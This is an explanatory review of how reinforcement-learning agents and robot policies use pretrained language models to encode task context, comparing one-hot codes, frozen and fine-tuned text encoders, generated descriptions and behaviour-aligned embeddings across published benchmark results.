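# How decision-making agents use pretrained language models for task context, and how reliable that context is

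## What task context is and why an agent needs it

Task context is any extra input that a decision-making agent can use to identify its task or learn something about it. Agents that handle many tasks need it because what they observe often fits more than one task. Suppose a robot arm stands over a table that holds a carrot, a plate and a small sink. The first camera image is the same whether the task is to put the carrot on the plate or in the sink, so the arm can tell which to do only from the instruction. Both tasks come from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the ways in which a robot's task can differ from one it already knows.

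An agent can get task context from a pretrained language model, a network trained on large amounts of text before it is used for the agent's task. The model can turn a written task description into a vector, a set of likely actions or a running commentary, which the agent takes as input. Whether this helps depends on what information the input adds.

### States, actions and contexts

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually describes a single task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s (for example, the positions of a robot arm, a carrot and a plate), and the agent takes an action a (a small movement of the gripper). A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step, with higher scores for better results. The policy π(a | s) maps what the agent observes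 to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In modern work it is nearly always a neural network. The best policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counted for less. Many agents learn by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns its policy from recorded behaviour and rewards, without new trials.

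A contextual Markov decision process covers a whole family of tasks. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) define it as a Markov decision process with an added context c, which is drawn from a probability distribution at the start of each episode and then stays fixed. The context may change the rewards, the transitions (or dynamics), the starting state or what the agent can see, but not the available actions. For the robot arm, c might be the goal, which changes the rewards, or the weight of the carrot, which changes the dynamics. Conditioning the policy on c means giving it c as an input, so that π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, c).

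Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, show why an agent can need task context, using a process with only three states. In the original version, one action leads to a state worth 10 points. In a second version, the transitions differ and the same action leads to a state worth 1. In a third, the action leads to the original state, but that state is now worth 1. An agent that cannot tell the versions apart cannot respond to the change. They also argue more generally that, for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or the best actions differ in some state reachable in both. A policy that depends only on the state s acts the same way there in both contexts, so it is suboptimal in at least one. A policy that is optimal in every context is therefore guaranteed to exist only if it can take the context as input.

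Biedenkapp (2026) gives an even smaller case in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. Action and context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. If both contexts are equally likely, every policy that cannot see the context averages a reward of one half, however long it trains. A policy that sees the context can score 1 every time.

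This argument does not hold when the observation itself reveals the context, as it sometimes does, and the exception matters in practice. If the sink is on the table only when the task involves it, the image identifies the task and the instruction is redundant. In tests on ten simulated tasks, *ReSteer* (2026) reports that a robot policy can often infer what to do from vision alone, so it may ignore the instruction.

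### Identity, similarity and unobserved facts

Task context can identify the task, show how similar it is to other tasks, or supply facts about the world that the agent has not observed. People tend not to distinguish between these when they credit a language model with helping an agent, but a claim about each one needs its own evidence.

The simplest kind of task context only identifies the task. A one-hot code does this with a list of numbers, one per task, in which the current task has a 1 and all the others have 0. *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization* (2020) treats such codes as the minimum that methods relying on task descriptions require. Every one-hot code is the same distance (√2) from every other, so "put carrot on plate" is no closer to "put carrot in bowl" than to "open the drawer". For a task absent from training,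 the code is worse than uninformative. Its entry was 0 in every training example, so learning never adjusted the weights attached to that entry, and setting it to 1 makes the policy use their arbitrary initial values. The random seed that generates a game level also identifies the level exactly but, as Benjamins and colleagues point out, has no semantic content.

Representing how similar tasks are requires something richer than a one-hot code, such as an embedding. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a network produces to represent something, here a piece of text or a record of behaviour, and two embeddings can be near or far apart. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaces one-hot codes with embeddings from pretrained language models so that tasks with similar meanings have nearby embeddings. What the policy has learned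 about one task may then carry over to similar tasks.

Agents can also learn which tasks are similar without using language. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes task embeddings, learned across simulated control and manipulation tasks, that come to reflect similarities between tasks as well as their identities. The advantage of a text encoder is that it can place a task relative to others before the agent has trained on it.

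A text description seems to capture only part of the real similarity between tasks. Partial evidence comes from a related problem in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025), which predicts how well robot policies will perform on different tasks. Language-based task vectors did consistently better than random ones, as one would expect if language carries shared structure. But they did worse than the best vectors the researchers could fit, perhaps because a description omits what the scene looks like. The gap varied with the kind of task. Similar wording can also mislead. *LIMT* (2024), which conditions a policy on precomputed language embeddings, acknowledges that the embeddings can conflict when tasks have similar descriptions but different dynamics.

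The right action may depend on unobserved facts that a camera does not show, such as the friction of a joint or the weight of a closed box. Some of these facts are general knowledge. Gao and colleagues list instructions that require knowing that tennis balls are green, or which object on a table could be used to clean up a mess. Benjamins and colleagues note that a context feature can help without specifying exactly how the dynamics change, as long as it indicates how one version of the environment relates to another.

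Any set of distinct sentence embeddings can identify the training tasks, as can one-hot codes or random vectors. Success on those tasks is therefore no evidence that the agent has used knowledge from the language model's pretraining. A claim that it has must rest on the embeddings conveying similarities between tasks or facts the agent hasn't observed. To support that claim, an experiment must show that language vectors help the agent learn related tasks faster than plain identifiers do, or perform better on tasks it never trained on.

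### Where the context comes from

Sometimes the context is already available. A simulator has exact values for gravity and mass, and a robot may have a sensor that weighs its load. When there is no such measurement, a person can demonstrate the task. This shows a lot about the required motion, but it takes the person's time for each new task.

The agent can also learn the task context by acting. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) trains an encoder that compresses the transitions seen so far in an episode into a context vector. At the first step there are no transitions, so the vector is all zeros and the agent acts without context. Mistakes made this way matter little in a simulator but may be expensive on a real robot.

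Exploration can also be slow. *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization* gives the example of an agent that maps an entire maze when it needs only one fact about it. When rewards are sparse, the agent's experience identifies the task poorly. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem for agents that learn offline and must then recognise a task from data they collect themselves.

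A sentence describing the task takes almost no effort to write, and the agent can have it before the first trial. *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some idea of how much language can help. Its method trains on several objectives at once, one of which aligns recorded behaviour with language. Removing that objective hurt performance more than removing any other on all four benchmarks. On Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it lowered the return by 424.5, compared with 345.2 for removing the objectives that predict rewards and dynamics. The paper connects this drop to the agent's starting point on a new task, before it has any experience there. However, text contains only what its writer knew and thought to mention.

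### What the true context is worth

Research on contextual reinforcement learning without language has directly tested whether a perfect description of the context would help an agent, a question that comes before whether a language model's description helps. The experiments compare an agent given the true value of c with another trained on the same mix of contexts without it.

Benjamins and colleagues first tested whether an agent could benefit from knowing its task context. They varied the length of the pole in CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and compared a general agent that could not see the length with specialists each trained on a single length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower and completed around 40% fewer episodes. They then added the true context to the agent's observations, with mixed results. The context made learning faster and more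 stable for a simulated walker in a fluid of varying thickness, but made no meaningful difference on average for a pendulum of varying length. When pole length and gravity varied together in CartPole, the agent without the context did much better. The researchers suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancelled out, so the context gave the agent no useful information.

Results from later experiments are similarly uneven. The scores in the table below come from Ndir and colleagues; Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*; and Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), *Dynamic Context Scheduling*. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

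| Source | What varied | True context given | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndir and colleagues | MountainCar: engine power, including reversed | 1,104,599 | 1,722 |
| Ndir and colleagues | Pendulum: length | −80,745 | −115,649 |
| Ndir and colleagues | CartPole: time between observations | 283,847 | 287,170 |
| Ndir and colleagues | Ant (four-legged robot): body mass | −20,673 | 57,552 |
| Benad and colleagues | Environments where one policy can suit all contexts | 0.71 | 0.71 |
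| Benad and colleagues | Environments where contexts need incompatible actions | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Mráz and Biedenkapp | CartPole: pole length | 429 | 410 |
| Mráz and Biedenkapp | BipedalWalker: position of a load | 31 | 92 |
| Mráz and Biedenkapp | CarRacing: position of a load | −86 | 104 |

The two rows from Benad and colleagues largely explain when the context helps. The researchers sorted their environments in advance by whether a single policy could do well throughout without the context. The true context added nothing in environments where one could, such as those with moderate changes in gravity. In the others, the context reversed or swapped the controls, so a policy without it could only compromise between incompatible responses. The huge gain in MountainCar fits this account because Ndir and colleagues included negative engine power, which makes the same command push the car in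 the opposite direction.

That explains why the context is sometimes useless, but not why it is sometimes harmful, as with Ant and the walker. Mráz and Biedenkapp suggest overfitting. Their walker trained on only three fixed load positions, and a policy that is given the position may learn a separate habit for each one instead of a general habit. With the context, the walker reached 151 under the best training schedule that shifted the load during episodes, compared with 131 under the best schedule without the context. CarRacing is harder to explain. Agents given the context failed there under both kinds of training, although the ordinary-training comparison deserves some caution because it had five runs per condition and results varied widely among the agents without context. Biedenkapp concludes that appending context to the observation is "no silver bullet", in part because it can require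 quite different training settings.

These results apply only partly to language, because they are almost entirely about changes in dynamics. Of the 145 context features in the benchmark library that Benjamins and colleagues built, 99% affect the dynamics and 4% affect the reward. Instructions mostly change the goal, and different goals are much more likely to require conflicting actions than small differences in mass are. Knowing which task it faces therefore probably matters more for the arm and the carrot than for a pendulum. Still, the results show that correct information about a task doesn't always improve the policy that receives it. Even an exact number can fail to help or make the policy worse, and the same is true of an accurate sentence.

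### New tasks, new wordings and new layouts

Zero-shot transfer means performing an unseen task without further training on it. Kirk and colleagues formalise the general problem with a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and score the policy on the test set with no additional learning. When the context is a number, such as a mass, a test value lies either inside the training range (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). Tasks described in words have no such obvious scale, so it is unclear what would lie between "open the drawer" and "wipe the table".

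*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) describes transfer to new contexts as impossible when the training contexts are few and the agent has neither enough structure to exploit nor prior information. The paper's method assumes that rewards and dynamics change smoothly with the context, and that the agent can observe how they change. Pretrained language models might provide the prior information when no equations describe those changes.

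Testing that hope requires defining "new". Gao and colleagues classify each change to a base task by whether it alters the initial image, the instruction, or the actions an expert would take. A held-out paraphrase, which is a trained task worded in a way that did not appear in training, changes only the instruction, for example from "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot". A new layout, with the carrot somewhere else, changes the image and the required motion but not the instruction. Moving from "put carrot on plate" to "put carrot in sink" changes the instruction and the motion but not the initial image. This counts as an unseen task if no training example had the sink as the goal.

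An agent can pass some of these tests with very little help from language. If the scene already identifies the job, the agent can handle a new layout by looking and ignore the instruction. It can handle a paraphrase if the text encoder gives both wordings nearly the same vector, but this shows only that the encoder recognises synonyms, not that the policy could act on an instruction with a new meaning. An unseen task in a familiar scene is the harder test because the agent can still physically carry out the old behaviour, which is now wrong.

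Benchmarks do not always separate these changes. In the version of Meta-World that *MATE* (2026) uses, each episode draws one of ten manipulation tasks and randomises the positions of objects and goals. The agent is not told which task it has. A high average score shows that the agent can recognise ten known tasks in many arrangements, but a test of whether it can use a description of a new task would need a task outside those ten.

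## Turning a task description into a vector

A neural network policy takes numbers as input, so an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" has to become numbers before the policy can use it. Most systems do this in two stages. A pretrained language model M turns the text into one or more vectors. A small network h, the projection, then converts those vectors to the size and scale that the policy expects:

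z = h(M(text))

M usually stays frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its pretrained weights, so it keeps what it learned about language. The projection h starts from random weights and learns together with the policy. When the policy outputs a wrong action, the training procedure traces the error back through the policy and h and adjusts the weights of both. In this way, h learns which parts of M's knowledge of language matter for acting.

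### From tokens to a projected vector

The language model first splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens (in models built to generate text, only the earlier ones). The vector for "plate" therefore differs between "put the carrot on the plate" and "take the carrot off the plate". A layer's output vectors are called its hidden states, and most systems use those of the final layer.

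One option is to pool the hidden states into a single vector, for example by averaging them. *JEPA Dots* (2026) uses a small frozen sentence encoder, MiniLM, that gives 384 numbers per instruction. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) takes a single vector from the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, rescales it to a standard length and passes it through a small trained network. The policy's input at time t is then

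c_t = v_t ‖ q_t ‖ h(normalize(CLIP(text)))

where v_t describes the camera image, q_t describes the state of the robot's joints and gripper, and ‖ means joining vectors end to end.

The other option is to keep one vector per token. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, pad or cut each instruction to 32 tokens, keep each token's final hidden state, and multiply it by a shared trained matrix. The part of the policy that produces actions uses cross-attention to weight these 32 vectors individually, along with 512 from two cameras and one for the robot's own state. A policy can then draw directly on the word "middle" in "open the middle drawer", whereas in a pooled vector that detail is mixed with the rest of the instruction.

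In either format, the projection is tiny. One of the systems below converts vectors of 1,024 numbers to vectors of 960 using a matrix with just under a million weights, while many language models have hundreds of millions or billions.

The language model also needs to run only once per instruction, because the text does not change while the robot moves. *JEPA Dots* stores the vectors for all 40 of its tasks in advance. Sun and colleagues found that their policy takes 6.1 milliseconds per call with stored text vectors and 10.4 milliseconds when it encodes the instruction each time.

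Early generalist robot policies used frozen text encoders. Sun and colleagues recount that RT-1 paired an image network with a frozen sentence encoder, and that Octo fed frozen embeddings from the language model T5 to a small policy network. Many later systems are vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. They process the instruction and the current image together.

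A drawback of joint processing is that the features representing the instruction shift whenever the image does. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this on a policy with two visual pathways, one of which also reads the instruction. When they gave that pathway a fixed dummy image and left the other with the real scene, success on reworded instructions rose from 46.8% to 61.6%.

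### Comparing encoders on the same robot tasks

Sun and colleagues varied only the language input, keeping the image encoder, the action-producing network and the number of training steps the same. They used 18 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, with 500 demonstrations per task. Each task came with one instruction, so they had a language model write 50 paraphrases for training and 10 more for testing. They ran every trained policy 100 times on each task, using new kitchen layouts and only the test paraphrases.

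| Language input | Parameters (millions) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3 |
| One-hot code | – | 37.4 |
| T5-base | 110 | 44.5 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 47.8 |
| mmBERT-base | 307 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL text model | 1,721 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,617 | 55.0 |
| NeoBERT, fine-tuned | 222 | 55.1 |
| NeoBERT, frozen | 222 | 55.6 |

Without language, the policy picks more or less at random among the tasks the scene allows, and is usually wrong. This confirms that the images alone do not identify the task, so the benchmark requires the policy to use its task context.

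The four highest scores are too close to rank. With 1,800 test runs per policy, chance in the test runs alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.2 points. Sun and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so the scores include an unknown amount of luck in training. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) found that changing only the random seed for training moved average success on another robot benchmark by about one point in either direction. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the 11-point gap between NeoBERT and T5-base.

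Newer pretraining methods seem to matter more here than the number of parameters, although there are too few models to establish this. Gemma 2 has about twelve times as many parameters as NeoBERT and did no better, and mmBERT is larger than NeoBERT but scored five points lower. The older encoders, BERT and T5, came last among the text models.

The larger models had little opportunity to show an advantage. All 18 tasks were in the training data, so the language model only had to make clear which one a new sentence referred to. A good small encoder can presumably do that as well as a large one for short instructions in everyday English. No instruction asked for an unfamiliar object or a new combination of steps, which Sun and colleagues list among the study's limitations.

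### Why did a correct label do worse than text?

One-hot codes scored 18 points below frozen NeoBERT, which is surprising. A one-hot code identifies the task without error and is unaffected by paraphrasing, so one would expect it to set the upper limit for tasks the policy has trained on. Sun and colleagues report the gap but do not explain it.

Policies can perform well with task labels instead of language. MINERVA has no language encoder and learns a vector for each of 40 tasks. This is mathematically the same as multiplying a one-hot code by a trained matrix, which selects one of the matrix's rows. A version with only 0.54 million parameters reaches 95.1% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks. The policy relies on the labels, since success in a slightly larger version fell from 96.75% to about chance when Sendai and colleagues scrambled which label went with which task.

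Two differences between the set-ups could matter. LIBERO tests policies in the scenes they trained on, whereas Sun and colleagues randomised the kitchens. MINERVA also uses the task vector to adjust how its image network processes the picture, while Sun and colleagues fed the language input only to the network that produces actions.

There are at least three possible reasons for the 18-point difference. First, text vectors may place related tasks near each other, so that demonstrations of opening one door help with another. Second, an instruction gives the policy up to 32 vectors, while a label probably gives it only one, which may have little effect among 512 image vectors. Third, the 50 training paraphrases may have provided useful variation that a constant label lacks.

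A control that gives each task its own fixed set of 32 random vectors would help to separate these explanations. If a policy using those vectors matched the one using NeoBERT, the format would be responsible rather than the meaning of the text. The study has no such control, so its result is only suggestive evidence that policies benefit from the similarities that text encoders capture.

### Reworded instructions and the choice of encoder

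*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks the encoders differently. It compared three frozen encoders on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90. The paper's own policy succeeded 94.3% of the time with T5-small, 88.9% with CLIP and 81.2% with BERT. The paper suggests that T5 does best because its text-to-text pretraining captures more of a sentence's structure. But a second policy, modelled on Octo, did marginally better with CLIP (85.7%) than with T5-small (84.7%), and scored 79.3% with BERT. T5 beat BERT with both policies, whereas Sun and colleagues found the reverse with the base-size models. The best encoder evidently depends on the policy or the tasks.

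The differences between encoders are larger when the policy has seen few wordings in training. In *TeNet*, Bighashdel and Luck (2026) trained policies on ten Meta-World tasks with ten plain descriptions of each, then tested them on increasingly elaborate paraphrases. On the plain descriptions, policies reached a success rate of 0.99 with either BERT or the much larger and newer Llama-3 8B as the encoder. On moderately reworded descriptions, the rate was 0.95 with Llama and 0.89 with BERT. On the hardest paraphrases, it was 0.89 with Llama and 0.82 with BERT.

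Yin and Zhang found a far bigger effect. They trained a policy on one wording for each of ten tasks, using frozen T5-large to encode the text. The policy succeeded in 92% of trials with the original wording and 91% with a hand-written paraphrase. When they replaced T5 with the text-generating part of SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, success was 85% with the original wording but only 41% with the paraphrase. Testing only the original wording would have made the two encoders look similar. With T5, success still fell to 72.5% on a larger and harder set of paraphrases.

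Training on varied wordings can make up for some of this. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) describes a small policy trained with 20 paraphrases for each of 40 instructions. Without the paraphrases, its score on reworded instructions dropped by 12.3 points, while its scores under six kinds of non-linguistic change stayed the same. Paraphrases may also partly explain why Gemma 2 did no better than NeoBERT in the kitchens. With 50 per task, the policy and its projection had plenty of examples from which to learn which differences in wording to ignore, so a better language model had less to add.

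### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Fine-tuning the language model means continuing to train its weights on the robot data. In the kitchen study, this made no measurable difference for NeoBERT (55.1% success, against 55.6% with frozen weights), although fine-tuning the image encoder raised success from 32.6% to 55.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the robot's gripper and workspace look unlike anything in the image encoder's pretraining data, whereas the instructions are short and use ordinary words.

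That result does not hold for every encoder. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned CLIP text encoder did substantially better than a frozen one on LIBERO. With the frozen encoder, the policy often carried out the wrong task in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, which may not have taught it to separate two sentences that mention the same objects but ask for different actions. If its vectors for "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" are nearly identical, a small projection has to magnify a tiny difference. This is a guess, but it would explain why the errors appeared where the image could not show which task was meant.

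LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a middle course between freezing the text encoder and fine-tuning it. It keeps the original weights frozen and trains small additional matrices alongside them. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) adapts CLIP's text encoder this way. The clearest comparison is from outside robot control. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) trains a network to estimate how much influence an agent has over its future. On a simple grid world described in text, the typical error was about 0.107 bits with a frozen encoder and 0.056 with LoRA. Training broke down when the researchers fine-tuned the whole encoder or just its last two layers, though they note that other settings might have prevented this.

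A frozen encoder is a sensible default when it already separates the tasks, which is easy to check by comparing the vectors for instructions that the policy must not confuse. A robot dataset may contain only a few dozen distinct sentences, and an encoder fine-tuned on them could lose some of the broader knowledge of language that made it useful. This loss would not show up in average scores on the wordings used in training.

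### Having the language model write first

In the systems described so far, the language model only reads the task description. It can also generate text about the task, which the system then turns into the vector. This text can include details the instruction omits, such as what the kitchen will look like when the job is done.

Wang, Pang and colleagues, in *INCLET*, do this in five steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B receives the instruction and imagines a scene before and after the task. For an instruction to turn on a burner, the knob is off at the start, and at the end it is on and the burner is hot.
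2. The model repeats this until there are five such pairs, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The system joins each pair with an arrow, "initial state → terminal state", and feeds all five back to the model with the instruction placed in front. The order matters because this kind of model reads from left to right. If the instruction came last, the first arrow's hidden state could not reflect it.
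4. It takes the final-layer hidden state at each arrow, the point at which the model has read the starting scene and must predict the outcome, and averages the five: θ = (h₁ + … + h₅)/5. Averaging dilutes irrelevant inventions, such as the smell of baking bread that one imagined kitchen contained.
5. It multiplies θ by a fixed random matrix A to get z = Aθ, a vector of only 16 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points if they keep enough dimensions, so tasks that were far apart should remain so.

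InCLET's random projection stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains only the policy. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in a simulated kitchen, with 15 wordings each, and eight tasks moving coloured balls, with 18 wordings each. They held back some wordings of every task for testing. Over three training runs, InCLET did better than policies given BERT or Llama embeddings of the instruction, on both familiar and held-out wordings. The paper presents these results as learning curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely. Removing either the imagined scenes or the random projection made the policy worse, and without the projection its results varied widely between runs.

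InCLET also beat a one-hot baseline, but that baseline gave every sentence its own code, so it failed on held-out wordings, whose codes the policy had never trained on. Wang and colleagues trained another policy on the true task label and treated it as the upper limit. With the coloured balls, InCLET came close to this limit but did not surpass it, as one would expect if the label is correct. This further suggests that the low one-hot score in Sun and colleagues' kitchens was peculiar to that set-up.

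InCLET appears to do better because its vectors for different wordings of one task are closer together than BERT or plain Llama embeddings, as two-dimensional plots show, so the policy has fewer distinct inputs to learn. Every task in the tests had been used in training, so the experiments show better handling of paraphrases but not zero-shot transfer. Wang and colleagues also expect the method to struggle with conditions and sequences, such as placing an apple only after an orange is in position, because a single before-and-after pair doesn't capture the order of events.

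LANCAR has the language model interpret a description of the surroundings instead of the goal. Shek, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LANCAR*, simulated a four-legged robot that walks over different kinds of ground. A person describes the terrain, for instance as a mountain road covered by ice, and GPT-4 answers multiple-choice questions about it: is the friction very low, low, medium, high or very high, and likewise for properties such as stiffness and damping. Each answer becomes a one-hot code of five numbers, and the system joins the codes together. Very low friction and very high damping give

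[1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]

The policy receives a short form filled in by GPT-4 rather than an embedding of the text. A person can read and correct the form, but it leaves out anything its questions don't cover.

Shek and colleagues trained the robot on eight terrains and tested it on ten. For five of these the description named the physical properties outright, and for the other five it was an everyday sentence that left GPT-4 to infer them. With their main learning algorithm, the context raised the average reward by 7.3% on the first five. On the everyday descriptions the scores for individual terrains work out at 9.3% above a robot with no context. (The paper's text gives 7.5%, but that is the margin over a version that had learned a label for each training terrain.)

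The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks. On the icy road, where knowing that ice is slippery should have been most useful, the robot with GPT-4's answers did slightly worse than the one with no context (12,162 against 13,051). The main algorithm also trains a linear policy, so a fixed context can only shift every action by a constant amount and cannot change how the robot reacts to its sensors. Three other algorithms, which allow more flexible policies, scored far lower overall and did not benefit consistently from the context. With one of them, soft actor-critic, the context reduced the reward on all five everyday terrains. LANCAR also doesn't include a version that encodes the person's sentence directly, so it doesn't show whether the interpretation step was better than an ordinary text embedding.

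### Similar wording and similar tasks

All of these methods depend on the distances between vectors, and the distances that text encoders produce do not always suit a robot. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* found that language embeddings predicted policies' success better than random vectors but worse than fitted ones. The embeddings gave too much weight to nouns, placing two tasks with the same object and different verbs closer together than two tasks with the same verb and different objects. For example, "open the drawer" would be nearer to "close the drawer" than to "open the cabinet".

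The researchers corrected for this by encoding the verbs separately and mixing the two embeddings:

e = 0.8 · e(verbs) + 0.2 · e(whole description) + 0.1 · noise

Many of the descriptions had almost identical embeddings, and adding a little random noise helped to separate them. The mixture predicted success better than the plain embeddings, most consistently on Meta-World's 50 tasks. Language helped more clearly on a set of 81 robot tasks that differed mainly in which object to handle, and much less on a set of 29 that were harder to tell apart.

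Even the corrected embeddings performed worse than the fitted ones. But the fitted embeddings cannot be used for a new task, because computing them requires the policies' results in advance.

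## Matching text vectors to how the environment behaves

Similar wording can also describe very different tasks when only a number changes. For a simulated cheetah, the instructions "run at 1.0 m/s" and "run at 2.9 m/s" differ by only two digits but require very different movement. A policy trained at 1.0 and 2.0 m/s might manage 1.5 m/s if the vector for 1.5 lay between the other two, but ordinary language pretraining doesn't guarantee that it does.

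One remedy is to train the text encoder further, so that its vectors reflect recorded behaviour in the environment. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this with T2DA, which learns offline and then attempts new tasks given only a sentence describing each one.

### Numbers and directions in text vectors

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested whether 24 text-embedding models give more similar vectors to physical quantities that are closer in size. In both of the models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was nearer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". They scored every model with Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings. A score of 100 means that closer quantities always have more similar vectors, and 0 means no relationship. The best model scored 50 and the average was 36. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity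 followed shared characters or tokens more closely than it followed numerical distance. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

Putting a number inside a sentence makes it even harder to detect from the vector. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200, each with two answers that differed only in the number (say, 220 and 180). The correct answer's vector was closer to the question's vector 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also put each whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same long sentence about a shareholder. With one of the stronger models, sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, the maximum, because the shared wording dominated the vectors. In three of T2DA's four benchmarks, each task description is also a fixed sentence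 in which only the numbers change.

Directions add another difficulty because they wrap around. One of T2DA's benchmarks has a four-legged robot, the Ant, walk in a direction given as an angle between 0 and 2π radians (about 6.28). Angles of 0.1 and 6.2 are only about 10 degrees apart, though they are at opposite ends of that range. The vectors should therefore form a ring. An encoder that placed every number in perfect order along a line would put these two similar directions far apart.

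Poorly arranged vectors may still contain the number. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's input vectors for number tokens have no clear order, but that the numbers' size can be partly recovered from deeper hidden states. A simple correction doesn't seem to be enough. When Opitz and Michail trained a linear model to reweight the embedding dimensions, the average score rose by only 3 points. A policy network can learn a more complicated decoding, but it has few examples to learn from, since each training task may supply only one number.

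Bighashdel and Luck found that control policies using frozen Llama-3 text vectors did worse on unseen speeds, directions and goal positions than policies given a short expert demonstration of the new task.

### Learning task vectors from behaviour

T2DA starts without any language. For each training task it has recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards. A transformer called the trajectory encoder, φ, compresses a trajectory τ into a vector z = φ(τ) of 256 numbers. Two small networks then take z, along with a state and an action, and predict the reward r̂ and the next state ŝ. Training minimises the average over time steps of

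L_world = (r_t − r̂_t)² + ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖²

A cheetah running at 1.0 m/s earns a high reward if its target is 1.0 m/s and a low one if its target is 2.9 m/s, even though the states and actions are the same. The networks can predict both rewards correctly only if z identifies the task, which here is the target speed. Because the reward changes gradually with the target, similar targets will probably get similar vectors.

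Zhang and colleagues compute z from one trajectory and use it to predict the rewards and states in another trajectory from the same task. If they used the same trajectory for both, the encoder could store that trajectory's details in z without learning what the task's trajectories have in common.

### Pulling each description towards its own task

The next stage freezes the trajectory encoder and trains the text encoder, ψ, to match it. Like CLIP, it uses a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder to make matching pairs similar and mismatched pairs dissimilar.

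Each training step takes N trajectories and their N descriptions, such as "Please run at the target velocity of" followed by a number. The similarity between trajectory i and description j is

s_ij = e^α · cos(W_D φ(τ_i), W_T ψ(l_j))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, W_D and W_T are trained matrices that map both kinds of vector into a shared space, and α is a trained number that sets the scale. The probability that the model assigns to the correct description for trajectory i is

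p_i = exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)

Let q_i be the corresponding probability of picking the correct trajectory for description i. The loss is then

L_align = −(1/2N) Σ_i (log p_i + log q_i)

(The formula printed in the paper sums only over matching pairs in the denominator. This appears to be a slip, as the text describes comparing all N × N pairs.)

For example, three tasks might have target speeds of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9 m/s. If every similarity is 0, each correct pair has a probability of 1/3, the same as guessing, and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the three matching similarities to 2 and leaves the others at 0, that probability rises to e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.79, and the loss falls to −ln 0.79 = 0.24. But if the text encoder gives two of the descriptions the same vector, each of them matches both of their trajectories equally well. The probability of the correct pair is then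 only 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = 0.47, and the loss on those tasks is 0.76. The encoder can reduce that loss only by giving the two descriptions different vectors, which requires it to encode the target speed.

A simpler loss would minimise the squared distance between each description's vector and its trajectory's vector. Bighashdel and Luck tried both this and a contrastive loss. Both improved on plain text vectors for unseen tasks, but the contrastive loss generally did better. They explain that the squared-distance loss has no term that pushes different tasks apart, so descriptions that differ only in a number may end up with nearly the same vector. Their contrastive version also includes a term that pushes descriptions away from each other.

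Contrastive training does not directly teach the order of the speeds, because it treats trajectories with targets of 1.1 m/s and 2.9 m/s as equally wrong matches for "1.0 m/s". Any order in the text vectors probably comes from the trajectory vectors they are trained to match. Two-dimensional plots in the T2DA paper are consistent with this. The cheetah's text vectors are scattered before alignment and form a line from slow to fast afterwards, while the Ant's aligned vectors form a ring.

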